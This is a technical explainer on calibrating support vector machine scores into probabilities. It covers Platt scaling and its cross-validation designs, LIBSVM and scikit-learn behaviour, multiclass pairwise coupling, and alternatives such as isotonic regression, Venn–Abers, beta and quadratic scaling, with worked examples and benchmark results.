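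Using ten folds instead of five reduces the mismatch, because each SVM then trains on 90% of the cases. The mismatch is larger when the sigmoid is fitted on a held-out 30% of the cases and the SVM is then retrained on all of them. Keeping the SVM that produced the held-out scores avoids the mismatch. Fitting one sigmoid per fold also avoids it, but makes the sigmoids noisier and predictions slower.

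With plenty of labelled cases, a held-out set is the best choice because it takes little compute and the sigmoid is fitted to the SVM in use. With few cases, pooling is usually better despite its small mismatch, because every case contributes to both the SVM and the sigmoid.

Leave-one-out almost removes the mismatch, but it takes a lot of computation and can go badly wrong when the features carry little information. Suppose there are ten positives and ten negatives, and the kernel is so narrow that each case is similar only to itself. With a heavy enough penalty on errors, the SVM gives every training case a score of exactly ±1, and its score for any new case is just its constant term, which is 0 when the classes are balanced. Leaving out one positive leaves nine positives against ten negatives and changes the constant to −1/19, while leaving out one negative changes it to +1/19. Every positive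 therefore gets a negative out-of-fold score and every negative gets a positive one, so the fitted sigmoid wrongly gives higher scores a lower probability of being positive. Using folds that all have the same class proportions prevents this.

### The cost of tuning

Computing time matters most when the SVM also needs tuning. Wu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test 121 combinations of C and the kernel's width parameter, with 11 values of each. They judged each combination by the labels that came from the probabilities, so they needed a second cross-validation inside each training set to fit the sigmoids. If the inner cross-validation also has five folds, this takes 121 × 5 × 6 = 3,630 SVM fits for two classes, compared with 605 without it.

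The LIBSVM documentation recommends choosing the settings first, without probabilities, and fitting the probability model only after finding good ones. This saves most of the computation, but it selects settings for accuracy rather than for the quality of the probabilities.

*TorchKM* speeds up cross-validation. It sets the labels of the left-out cases to zero instead of removing them. The margin y·f(x) is then zero whatever the score, so the loss on these cases is constant and they cannot influence the fit. The kernel matrix, which holds the similarities between all pairs of cases, stays the same for every fold, so the program needs to decompose it only once. With 10,000 cases and 100 features, training and tuning took 18 seconds, compared with 1,975 seconds for scikit-learn. Part of the gain comes from the graphics processor, since ThunderSVM, another library that uses one, took 63 seconds.

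### What LIBSVM does

LIBSVM uses the pooled design. With the probability option `-b 1`, it shuffles the training cases, computes out-of-fold scores by five-fold cross-validation and fits the sigmoid to them. It then scores new cases with an SVM trained on all the data.

The shuffle decides which cases share a fold, so A and B can change from one run to the next. Users of e1071, an R package that runs LIBSVM, had noticed this by 2009. *SVM probability output variation* (Lianoglou, 2009) quotes a question from Anders Carlsson, who had trained a model five times on the same data. Each model gave reproducible predictions, but the probabilities varied somewhat between models. *repeated execution of svm(e1071) gives different results* (Rose, 2011) reports three runs on the same data that gave three different sets of predictions.

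Fixing the random seed, which scikit-learn allows through `random_state`, makes the results repeatable but no more accurate, because the chosen shuffle is as arbitrary as any other. Refitting with several seeds shows how much a probability depends on the shuffle. If a case's probability varies between 0.6 and 0.8 across seeds, the second decimal place from any single run is not meaningful.

The predicted label can also differ from the class with the larger probability, since the SVM's own rule and a probability threshold of 0.5 can divide the cases at different scores. According to LIBSVM's documentation, its prediction program can therefore report different accuracies with and without the probability option. In scikit-learn's SVC, `predict` uses the SVM's rule, and `predict_proba` computes probabilities separately with the sigmoid (*sklearn/svm/_base.py*).

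A scikit-learn issue report, reposted by the software company Lightrun, notes that accuracy computed from `predict` and AUC computed from `predict_proba` may describe inconsistent predictions. With two classes and a negative A, the AUC is unaffected, but accuracy from `predict` doesn't show how well a threshold of 0.5 on the probabilities would work.

According to LIBSVM's documentation, the two rules usually have similar accuracy after proper tuning. Wu and colleagues found a clear exception on waveform, a data set with three classes. At some settings, the scores of the validation cases ran from 0.73 to 0.97 for one class and from 0.93 to 1.02 for another. All of these scores are positive, so the SVM's rule put every case in the same class. The sigmoid moved the threshold to about 0.95, which separated most of the cases. The SVM's rule had an error rate about two percentage points higher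 on waveform than the methods based on probabilities. On letter, a data set with 26 classes, its error rate was about three points lower.

According to the documentation for scikit-learn's SVC, the probabilities are meaningless on very small data sets. With ten cases, each of the five folds holds only two, so a random split can easily produce the kind of class imbalance that reversed the sigmoid above.

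### What changed in scikit-learn

For years, the usual way to get SVM probabilities in Python was `SVC(probability=True)`, which used LIBSVM to compute them. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the changelog for the June 2026 release, deprecates this option for both SVC and its variant NuSVC. The stated reason is that the option is not thread-safe, so it may not work correctly when several threads use it at once. It still works but triggers a warning. The developers plan to remove it in version 1.11, along with the attributes `probA_` and `probB_`, which hold the fitted A and B.

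The recommended replacement is `CalibratedClassifierCV(SVC(), ensemble=False)`, or `CalibratedClassifierCV(NuSVC(), ensemble=False)` for users of NuSVC. In the source code from August 2026, the check meant to adapt the warning for NuSVC misspells the internal name it looks for, so NuSVC users see the recommendation for SVC.

The `ensemble` setting chooses between the two cross-validation designs. With `ensemble=False`, scikit-learn pools the out-of-fold scores, fits one calibration map and makes predictions with a single SVM trained on all the data, as the old option did. With `ensemble=True`, it fits an SVM and a sigmoid for each fold and averages the probabilities. This second design is the default for cross-validation, so replacing the old option without setting `ensemble=False` produces a different model. With five folds, that model takes about five times as long to make predictions.

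The user can also calibrate on a held-out set by training the SVM, wrapping it in a `FrozenEstimator` and giving `CalibratedClassifierCV` the calibration set. The software then fits the calibration on all the data it receives, so the user has to make sure that none of it was used to train the SVM. If the two sets overlap, the software gives no warning and produces the overconfident curve described at the start of this section.

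CalibratedClassifierCV works from the SVM's scores, as Platt scaling requires, and uses the sigmoid by default. The issue report that Lightrun reposted had already suggested this replacement. Its author expected it to give comparable probabilities, with predicted labels that agree with them, and found it faster than the old option in quick tests on sparse data.

### More than two classes

LIBSVM handles k classes by training an SVM for every pair of classes, or k(k − 1)/2 SVMs. Its developers chose this over training one SVM per class against all the others because it takes less time. Each pair gets its own sigmoid. With 26 classes there are 325 pairs, and five-fold cross-validation brings the number of SVM fits to 1,950, though each fit uses only the cases from two classes.

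For a new case, the sigmoid for classes i and j gives r_ij, the estimated probability of class i if the case belongs to i or j. The software then combines these pairwise values into class probabilities p₁, …, p_k that add up to 1, a step Wu and colleagues call pairwise coupling.

If the pairwise values were consistent, r_ij would equal p_i/(p_i + p_j), which rearranges to r_ji p_i = r_ij p_j. Separately fitted sigmoids rarely give consistent values. Suppose three classes have r₁₂ = 0.8, r₁₃ = 0.7 and r₂₃ = 0.6. The odds of class 1 against class 2 are 4, and the odds of class 2 against class 3 are 1.5, so the odds of class 1 against class 3 should be 6. But r₁₃ gives odds of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

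No set of class probabilities fits all three values. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the one that comes closest in squared error:

$$\min_p \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} (r_{ji}p_i - r_{ij}p_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

Because the objective is quadratic, the solution comes from a set of linear equations. For the example these are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.13 & -0.16 & -0.21 & 1\\ -0.16 & 0.80 & -0.24 & 1\\ -0.21 & -0.24 & 0.85 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}p_1\\p_2\\p_3\\b\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\0\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

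The first diagonal entry is r₂₁² + r₃₁² = 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and the entry for classes 1 and 2 is −r₁₂r₂₁ = −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. The last row makes the probabilities sum to 1, and b is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. The solution is p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.19 and p₃ = 0.21. Wu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique and has no negative probabilities as long as every pairwise value is above zero.

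Class 3 ends up slightly ahead of class 2, even though class 2 had a probability of 0.6 in their direct comparison, because class 3 did better against class 1 (0.3, compared with 0.2 for class 2). The objective also multiplies each error by the probabilities of the classes being compared, so a comparison between two unlikely classes counts for less. This is sensible because the SVM for classes 2 and 3 was never trained on cases from class 1, so its output for such a case means little.

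LIBSVM solves the equations step by step. It updates the probability of one class, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and moves on to the next class. Starting from 1/3 for each class, the first update raises class 1 to 0.68, and further updates bring it to 0.60. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure always converges to the solution when the pairwise values are above zero.

Two simpler rules give noticeably different answers in the example. One is voting, which counts the pairwise comparisons each class wins. The other adds up each class's pairwise probabilities. Both then divide by the number of pairs.

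| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Sum of pairwise probabilities | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Pairwise coupling | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Voting exaggerates the differences between classes. Here it gives class 3 a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite if the case belongs to class 3. The sum tends to make the classes look too similar. It always gives the same winner as Hastie and Tibshirani's earlier coupling method if that method weights all pairs equally.

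Wu and colleagues compared the methods on seven data sets with between 3 and 26 classes, using 20 random selections of training and test cases from each. The error rates were close when there were few classes. On the letter data set, with 300 training cases, pairwise coupling and voting both had error rates more than four percentage points lower than Hastie and Tibshirani's method. But voting's Brier scores were so much worse than the others that Wu and colleagues left voting's scores off their plots. Pairwise coupling was the only one of the three to do well on both measures when there were many classes.

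The replacement in scikit-learn, CalibratedClassifierCV, handles multiclass problems differently. According to Train in Data's *The Complete Guide to Platt Scaling*, it fits one sigmoid per class, for that class against all the others, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With three classes, if the sigmoids give 0.70, 0.30 and 0.25, the total is 1.25 and the final probabilities are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. SVC still trains its SVMs on pairs of classes, but it combines their outputs into one score per class, which the sigmoids take as input. So with three or more classes, switching to CalibratedClassifierCV changes the probabilities even with `ensemble=False`. Anyone who needs pairwise coupling after version 1.11 can still get it by running LIBSVM directly.

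## When the sigmoid has the wrong shape, and what to fit instead

With good data and a sound algorithm, Platt scaling finds the best sigmoid, but that sigmoid can still be far from the true probabilities, depending on how the scores are spread within each class.

### When the sigmoid is exact

Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of positives and negatives, and let g₊ and g₋ be the densities of their scores. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds at a score f:

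$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} + \log\frac{g_+(f)}{g_-(f)}.$$

Platt scaling is exact when the right-hand side is a straight line in f. Suppose the scores in each class are normal, with means m₊ and m₋ and the same variance σ². The logarithm of each density contains −(f − m)²/(2σ²), and when one is subtracted from the other the f² terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} + \frac{m_+-m_-}{\sigma^2}\,f - \frac{m_+^2-m_-^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

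If the two classes are equally common and their scores have means of 1 and −1, each with a variance of 1, the log-odds are 2f. The exact sigmoid then has A = −2 and B = 0, and a score of 1 gets a probability of 0.88.

Normal scores are only one case. Böken (2023), in *Improving Prediction Accuracy Using Dynamic Information*, proves that the sigmoid is exact whenever the two densities have the form

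$$g_+(f) = \gamma(f)\,\beta_+e^{\alpha_+ f}, \qquad g_-(f) = \gamma(f)\,\beta_-e^{\alpha_- f},$$

and that an exact sigmoid always implies this form. The factor γ(f) can be any positive function, because it cancels in the ratio. Normal distributions with equal variances fit this pattern, as do exponential distributions and gamma distributions with the same shape parameter. (Böken also lists chi-squared distributions with equal degrees of freedom, but there both classes have the same density, so the score carries no information.)

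The gamma case shows that a sigmoid can still be the right shape when the two classes' scores have unequal variances. Suppose the classes are equally common and their scores follow gamma distributions with a shape parameter of 2, with a rate of 1 for the positives and 3 for the negatives. The positives' scores then have nine times the variance of the negatives', and both distributions are skewed, but the log-odds are still a straight line, 2f − 2.20.

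Böken also points out that a calibration map that always rises with the score does not assume a perfect ranking, contrary to what several papers on rival methods claim. In the normal example above, the log-odds rise steadily with the score, yet the AUC is 0.92, whereas a perfect ranking would have an AUC of 1.

Platt justified the sigmoid by the shape of the score histograms, which looked exponential only for cases with a margin of at most 1. As Böken points out, both classes meet that condition only for scores between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the sigmoid is an extrapolation.

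When the assumption holds, it is hard to do better than the sigmoid. Böken simulated 16 data sets with normal scores of equal variance and ranked nine ways of getting probabilities. By log loss, Platt scaling had an average rank of 1.94, behind the true probabilities at 1.25, while isotonic regression had 6.69. By ECE with ten bins, Platt scaling had an average rank of 5.38, behind a version of simple binning at 4.12. The fitted sigmoids differed from the truth only by small estimation errors, so the worse rank reflects a flaw in the ECE rather than in the sigmoid.

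### Classes with different spreads

Now keep the means at 1 and −1 but give the positives a standard deviation of 1 and the negatives 2. The f² terms no longer cancel:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log 2 + \frac{(f+1)^2}{8} - \frac{(f-1)^2}{2} = 0.318 + 1.25f - 0.375f^2.$$

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues derive the general version of this formula in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2026). Here the log-odds peak at f = 1.25/0.75, or about 1.67, where the probability is 0.80. They then fall because the negatives' scores are more widely spread than the positives'.

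With unlimited calibration data, the sigmoid with the lowest log loss has log-odds of about 0.86f − 0.11. It compares with the truth as follows.

| Score | True probability | Best sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The largest errors are at the highest scores. The true probability drops below one half above a score of 3.57, but only about 0.8% of cases score that high, so these errors barely affect the average log loss. They matter a great deal to someone who acts only on the highest-scoring cases, and an ensemble that averages probabilities will include the predicted 0.96 without correcting it.

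### Scores, log-odds or probabilities as input

The sigmoid can also have the wrong shape because of its input. Platt designed it for SVM scores, which can take any value. People now also use it to recalibrate models that already output probabilities, such as random forests and neural networks, and often input those probabilities without transforming them first.

If q is the model's probability, the fitted curve has log-odds of −Aq − B, a straight line in q. To leave a calibrated model's probabilities unchanged, the log-odds would have to equal log(q/(1 − q)), which no straight line can match because it curves and goes to infinity at both ends. For example, a line that is right at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 turns 0.99 into 0.91 and cannot produce any probability above 0.91.

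Converting q to log-odds first fixes this. Setting A = −1 and B = 0 then returns the model's probabilities unchanged. A steeper slope corrects underconfidence, and a flatter one corrects overconfidence. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software has to clip it. Berta and colleagues clip the log-odds at around ±90.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, studied a common case of this error. When positives are rare, people often train on all the positives and only a fraction r of the negatives. This inflates the predicted odds by a factor of 1/r. If q is the correct probability in the reduced data, the correct probability p in the full population satisfies

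$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log r + \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With r = 0.1, a prediction of 0.5 should become 0.09. A sigmoid with log-odds as input makes this correction exactly, with A = −1 and B = 2.30, but a sigmoid with probabilities as input cannot. A sigmoid on probabilities is exact only when the model pushes its predictions towards 0.5 in such a way that the true log-odds are linear in q.

Phelps and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known true probabilities. The table gives the root mean squared error of the calibrated probabilities, in percentage points, for data with 2.08% positives and a million calibration cases. One method, a generalised additive model (GAM), replaces the straight line with a smooth curve fitted to the data. The formula method applies the equation above without fitting anything.

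| Model before calibration | Sigmoid on probabilities | Sigmoid on log-odds | GAM on log-odds | Isotonic regression | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the reduced data | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pushed towards 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| Pushed towards 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 5.69 |
| Random errors | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The formula works only if the model itself is accurate. Isotonic regression has the same error in the first three rows because it uses only the order of the predictions, which these distortions don't change. Fitting the sigmoid to probabilities can also mislead someone choosing between models, because afterwards the model whose predictions were pushed towards 0.5 has only about a ninth of the perfect model's error.

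Phelps and colleagues then trained a small neural network on real forest data. The data set had 38,500 cases, 7.14% of them positive, and they kept about a tenth of the negatives for training. The Brier score, multiplied by 100, was 2.447 for the sigmoid on probabilities, 2.271 for the sigmoid on log-odds, 2.281 for the formula and 2.321 for isotonic regression. This is one network on one data set, but the order agrees with the theory. Berta and colleagues have since used log-odds as the input for all their sigmoid-based methods.

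An SVM avoids the problem as long as its raw scores go into the sigmoid. Undersampling its training data is also harmless if the calibration set keeps the true class proportions, because undersampling only adds a constant to the log-odds, and fitting B corrects for it.

### Early alternatives for SVMs

In 2004, Rüping compared several ways of turning SVM scores into probabilities, in the same experiments on 11 data sets that tested kernel logistic regression. Some of these methods need almost no fitting. The crudest applies a fixed sigmoid, and another maps scores between −1 and 1 linearly onto the range 0 to 1 and clips the rest. Rüping proposed refining the clipping method by assigning scores above 1 the observed fraction of positives among them, and doing the same for scores below −1.

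Binning divides the scores into intervals and uses the fraction of positives in each. Ursula Garczarek's beta scaling transforms the scores with beta distribution functions. It differs from beta calibration, a later method described below. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Method | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.0912 | 0.0770 |
| Beta scaling, two-class version | 0.0915 | 0.0819 |
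| Rüping's method | 0.0933 | 0.0904 |
| Linear stretch with clipping | 0.0970 | 0.0916 |
| Fixed sigmoid | 0.0975 | 0.0946 |
| Binning, 10 bins | 0.1201 | 0.0939 |
| Binning, 50 bins | 0.1301 | 0.1106 |

Rüping concluded that the simple method performed about as well as the complicated ones. That is fair for the linear kernel, where the simple method's error was 2% higher than Platt scaling's. With the RBF kernel, its error was 17% higher, and its cross-entropy was significantly worse on five data sets and significantly better on one.

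Binning did worse with 50 bins than with 10 for both kernels. The smallest data set had 106 cases, so 50 bins would hold about two cases each. But too few bins give the same probability to cases that should have different ones. Rüping did not test isotonic regression, which chooses the bins from the data.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all curves that satisfy this condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this in a few steps:

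1. Sort the cases by score and start with each label, 0 or 1, as its own estimate.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, pool the two groups and give both their common average.
3. Check the neighbours of the new group, and repeat until the estimates never fall.

Here it is for six cases.

| Score | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
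| After one pooling | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two poolings | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The positive at −0.8 comes before a negative, so the algorithm averages the two. Their average of 0.5 is still above the next label, 0, so the algorithm adds that case to the group. The result is a step function with three levels.

Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, including overconfidence at one end and underconfidence at the other. It cannot fit a probability that falls as the score rises. In the example with unequal spreads, even with unlimited data, it would assign the same probability, 0.76, to every score above about 0.92. That is close to the true probability at a score of 2 but far too high at 4.

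Isotonic regression's flexibility also lets it overfit. In the six-case example, any new case that scores above 1.7 gets a probability of 1, based on two positives. If one such case turns out negative, the log loss is infinite. Had the label at 1.7 been 0, the top level would have been 0.5. The ties are also misleading, because they raise the AUC on these six cases from 0.78 to 0.89 although the fit has added no information about new cases.

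Isotonic regression improves slowly with more data. Böken cites a bound under which its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases. The error of a sigmoid shrinks with the square root if its shape is right. At these rates, a thousand times as many cases would cut the isotonic error by a factor of 10 and the sigmoid error by a factor of about 32. If the sigmoid's shape is wrong, part of its error remains however much data there is.

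The steps are partly a choice, because the algorithm fixes the probabilities only at the calibration scores. Böken suggests joining these points with straight lines. A new case with a score of 0.6, between the cases at 0.4 and 1.0, would then get a probability of 0.56. This removes the jumps but leaves the probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends.

### Venn–Abers predictors

A Venn–Abers predictor deals with those zeros and ones by running isotonic regression twice for each new case. It adds the case to the calibration set with the label 0, refits, and takes the case's fitted probability as p₀. Then it does the same with the label 1 to get p₁. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how much a single label can change the probability.

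Take a new case with a score of 2.5 and the six calibration cases above. With the label 0, the algorithm pools it with the two positives below it, so p₀ = 2/3. With the label 1, it joins them at the top level, so p₁ = 1. For someone who needs a single number, Vovk and colleagues recommend, when log loss is the measure,

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

which gives 1/(1 − 2/3 + 1) = 0.75, where isotonic regression gives 1. For a score of 0.6, p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is 1, and the formula gives 0.57. Such a wide gap is a fair description of what six cases can tell.

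The combined probability never reaches 0 or 1, so the log loss is always finite. The method also guarantees that whichever of p₀ and p₁ matches the true label is calibrated, provided the new case and the calibration cases come from the same source in random order. This guarantee does not extend to the combined probability, because the true label isn't known in advance.

Venn–Abers predictors can correct the same distortions as isotonic regression, and they also cannot fit a curve that falls as the score rises. They overfit less at the ends, where the extra label moves the estimate away from 0 or 1. In the middle of a large calibration set, the extra label has little effect and the two methods nearly agree. The refitting need not be slow, because p₀ and p₁ change only when the new score passes a calibration score, so a program can compute all their values in advance.

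### Beta calibration

With few calibration cases, a curve with a small number of parameters is safer than a step function. Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced in 2017, starts from a model's probability q and fits three numbers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\log q - b\log(1-q) + c, \qquad a, b \ge 0.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the predicted probabilities in each class have a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. You can fit it with a logistic regression on two inputs, log q and −log(1 − q).

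The parameter a controls the curve near q = 0, where log q is large and negative, and b controls it near q = 1. The values a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.35 suit a model that is overconfident mainly in its high predictions. They leave 0.5 where it is, lower 0.99 to 0.93, and raise 0.01 only to 0.014. The method can also leave a calibrated model unchanged, by setting a = b = 1 and c = 0.

If a and b are equal, the beta calibration formula reduces to a sigmoid on log-odds. Böken uses this to show that Platt scaling and the two-parameter form of beta calibration are the same method, apart from a sigmoid transformation of the input. An earlier comparison on 41 data sets found beta calibration better than Platt scaling. Böken objects that the comparison applied Platt's sigmoid to probabilities, so its results partly reflect the wrong input.

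Beta calibration takes inputs between 0 and 1, so SVM scores first need a fixed transformation such as q = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The fitted log-odds then approach a line with slope a for very negative scores and a line with slope b for very positive ones, which puts a smooth bend in Platt's straight line. In the example with unequal spreads, a fit with a large a and a b near zero could follow the steep lower part of the curve and level off at the top. But the fit could not turn down, because neither slope can be negative.

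Three parameters leave limited room for overfitting, and most of the risk is at the ends of the prediction range. b depends heavily on cases with predictions near 1. If the calibration set has only a few of these, one or two unexpected labels can change b a good deal, which changes the probability of every high-scoring case.

### Quadratic scaling

To follow a curve that turns down, Berta and colleagues add a squared term. If L is the model's log-odds, quadratic scaling fits

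$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma L^2 + \alpha L + \beta.$$

This is the exact form for normal scores with unequal variances. Fitting it requires only ordinary logistic regression software, with L and L² as the two inputs, or f and f² for an SVM. In the example with unequal spreads, fitting it to a large calibration set would recover the coefficients −0.375, 1.25 and 0.318. Fitting a separate normal distribution to each class gives curves of the same form, but this method fits the labels directly, so it does not depend on the scores being normal.

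Berta and colleagues tested quadratic scaling on 104 two-class data sets with seven kinds of model, none of them an SVM. It lowered the log loss by 0.0181 on average, compared with 0.0154 for a sigmoid on log-odds. The two did about equally well with small calibration sets, and the advantage of quadratic scaling appeared as the sets grew.

The squared term can correct a curve that flattens, steepens or turns once. But every parabola turns somewhere, even if the true curve never does. Suppose the calibration scores run from −3 to 3 and chance variation in the labels produces a fit of 2f − 0.2f². The fitted curve rises over the whole calibration range, so the problem is easy to miss, but it peaks at a score of 5. For new cases, the predicted probability falls from 0.99 at a score of 5 to 0.10 at a score of 11.

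The turning point lies at −α/(2γ). If many calibration cases lie beyond it and few of them are positive, the fall in probability may be real. If no cases lie beyond it, it is safer to hold the probability constant past the last calibration score, or to penalise γ so that the fit stays close to a sigmoid unless the data clearly support a bend.

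## How well calibrated SVM probabilities turn out to be

A sigmoid is enough to calibrate an SVM if, on real data, the probability of the positive class is close to a sigmoid function of the SVM's score. The most detailed direct evidence comes from the 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover far more data sets, but one mostly reports averages over 21 classifiers, only one of which is an SVM, and the other includes no SVMs.

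### Ten learning methods in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested SVMs, neural networks, logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, single decision trees and four kinds of tree ensemble. Bagged trees and random forests average many trees grown on random samples of the data. Boosted trees and boosted stumps (trees with a single split) add trees one at a time, giving more weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong.

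The eight two-class problems ranged from census records to particle physics, and positives made up 3% to 53% of the cases. Each model was trained on 4,000 cases. A separate 1,000 cases were used both to fit the calibration map (Platt's sigmoid or isotonic regression) and to choose the best settings, such as the SVM's kernel. The test sets held between 4,366 and 35,222 cases.

Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before calibration. Calibration greatly improved SVMs, boosted trees, boosted stumps and naive Bayes, but it did not help bagged trees and made neural networks slightly worse. After calibration, boosted trees ranked first, followed by SVMs and then random forests by squared error, with those two in the opposite order by log loss.

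Using the same 1,000 cases for calibration and for choosing settings probably hurt isotonic regression a little, because its step function can overfit those cases and make a setting look better than it is. Neither step used the test sets, so the reported errors are sound.

### Why the reliability diagram is S-shaped

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana scaled SVM scores linearly to [0,1] and plotted a reliability diagram for the particle physics problem. The curve was S-shaped, and they report similar behaviour on the other seven problems. Boosted stumps had the same distortion on all eight problems, and boosted trees had it on seven.

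They attribute the S-shape to maximum-margin methods in general. The scikit-learn user guide does too, and explains that these methods focus on cases near the decision boundary. The hinge loss fits that explanation, because pushing a case beyond a margin of 1 does not reduce the loss.

For SVMs, though, the linear stretch would produce an S-shape even without any such tendency. In the earlier example, the two classes are equally common and their scores are normal, with means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, so the true log-odds are 2f. In a sample of 1,000 cases the scores run from about −4 to 4, so the stretch maps a score f to (f + 4)/8.

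| Score | Stretched score | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

About 84% of the cases have stretched scores between 0.25 and 0.75. The true probability is exactly a sigmoid function of the stretched score, because the stretch is linear and the log-odds are linear in the original score. An S-shaped diagram therefore means that the sigmoid used in Platt scaling has roughly the right shape.

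It also means that the large improvement for SVMs in 2005 depends partly on an arbitrary starting point. A single outlying score would have squeezed the other stretched scores closer together and made the improvement look even larger. The error after Platt scaling doesn't depend on the stretch, because a linear stretch changes the fitted A and B but not the fitted probabilities. The SVM's place near the top of the final ranking is therefore unaffected.

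### How many calibration cases it takes

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling it each time. They ran ten trials per problem and averaged the squared error over the eight problems, for every method except single decision trees.

With small calibration sets, Platt scaling beat isotonic regression for all nine learning methods. Isotonic regression caught up somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases, depending on the learning method, and was always at least as good from 1,000 cases upwards. For SVMs and the two boosting methods, Platt scaling stayed ahead up to about 1,000 cases, beyond which the two calibration methods performed almost identically. Calibrating these three learning methods helped even with small sets. For neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression, calibration hurt performance when the sets were small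 and helped little when they were large.

The near-tie at 8,192 cases suggests that the sigmoid fits SVMs reasonably well. With that much data, isotonic regression can follow almost any rising curve closely, so it should have pulled ahead if the sigmoid had been badly wrong. It did pull ahead for naive Bayes, whose probabilities are too extreme and whose reliability diagram bends the opposite way. An average over eight problems could still hide one where the sigmoid fits poorly, and mistakes on a few very high scores hardly change the squared error.

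*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) supports the result for small samples, though not for SVMs. It calibrated several other models on a small validation set. One of its measures is the calibration slope, the slope from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. Platt scaling gave slopes between 0.79 and 1.00, while isotonic regression gave slopes between 0.51 and 0.83, a sign of overfitting. Isotonic regression never had the lower Brier score.

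The gains in that study also depended on the model. Platt scaling lowered the random forest's Brier score from 0.133 to 0.122 and the decision tree's from 0.174 to 0.163. For logistic regression and a neural network, the score changed by at most 0.001.

### An average over 21 classifiers

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on the 30 two-class problems in TabArena, a curated collection of tabular data sets. The classifiers included an SVM, older methods such as naive Bayes, and recent neural networks. They used five-fold cross-validation on each problem, and when a method needed a calibration set, they took it from the four training folds.

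Venn–Abers predictors lowered the log loss by 14.17% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.75%. But Platt scaling lowered it in only 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration and 63.2% for Venn–Abers. Isotonic regression raised the log loss slightly on average, as expected of a method that can output probabilities of 0 and 1.

Calibration can help in only half the cases and still produce an average gain of nearly 10% if the gains are much larger than the losses. For example, if half the cases improved by 21.5% and the other half got 2% worse, the average gain would be 9.75%. The largest gains probably came from classifiers with very poor probabilities. Before calibration, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and one of the neural networks tended to have a worse log loss than a constant forecast of the base rate, which left much room for improvement.

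The Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes less, changed much less. It fell by 4.14% for Venn–Abers, 3.91% for beta calibration, 3.74% for isotonic regression, and less than that for Platt scaling. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so the small gap between Venn–Abers and beta calibration is weak evidence that Venn–Abers is better.

The averages also hide large differences between classifiers. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old method that models each class with a normal distribution, but generally hurt CatBoost, a modern version of boosted trees. CatBoost, TabICL (a neural network pretrained on many tables) and the Explainable Boosting Machine were among the best classifiers before calibration, and all three usually ranked ahead of their own calibrated versions.

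### What the "uncalibrated" SVM was

Manokhin and Grønhaug discuss the average effects and a few individual classifiers, but not the SVM. Their averages are weak evidence about Platt scaling as Platt intended it, because the SVM's scores in their experiment had probably already been passed through a sigmoid.

They calculated a log loss for every classifier before calibration, so the SVM must have produced values between 0 and 1. They preferred implementations from libraries such as scikit-learn, where the SVC class produces probabilities only when the user switches on its internal Platt scaling. If they used that option, their "uncalibrated" SVM was already Platt-scaled, and every calibration method they applied to it was a second round of calibration. The paper doesn't name the option, and they could also have got values between 0 and 1 by rescaling the scores linearly.

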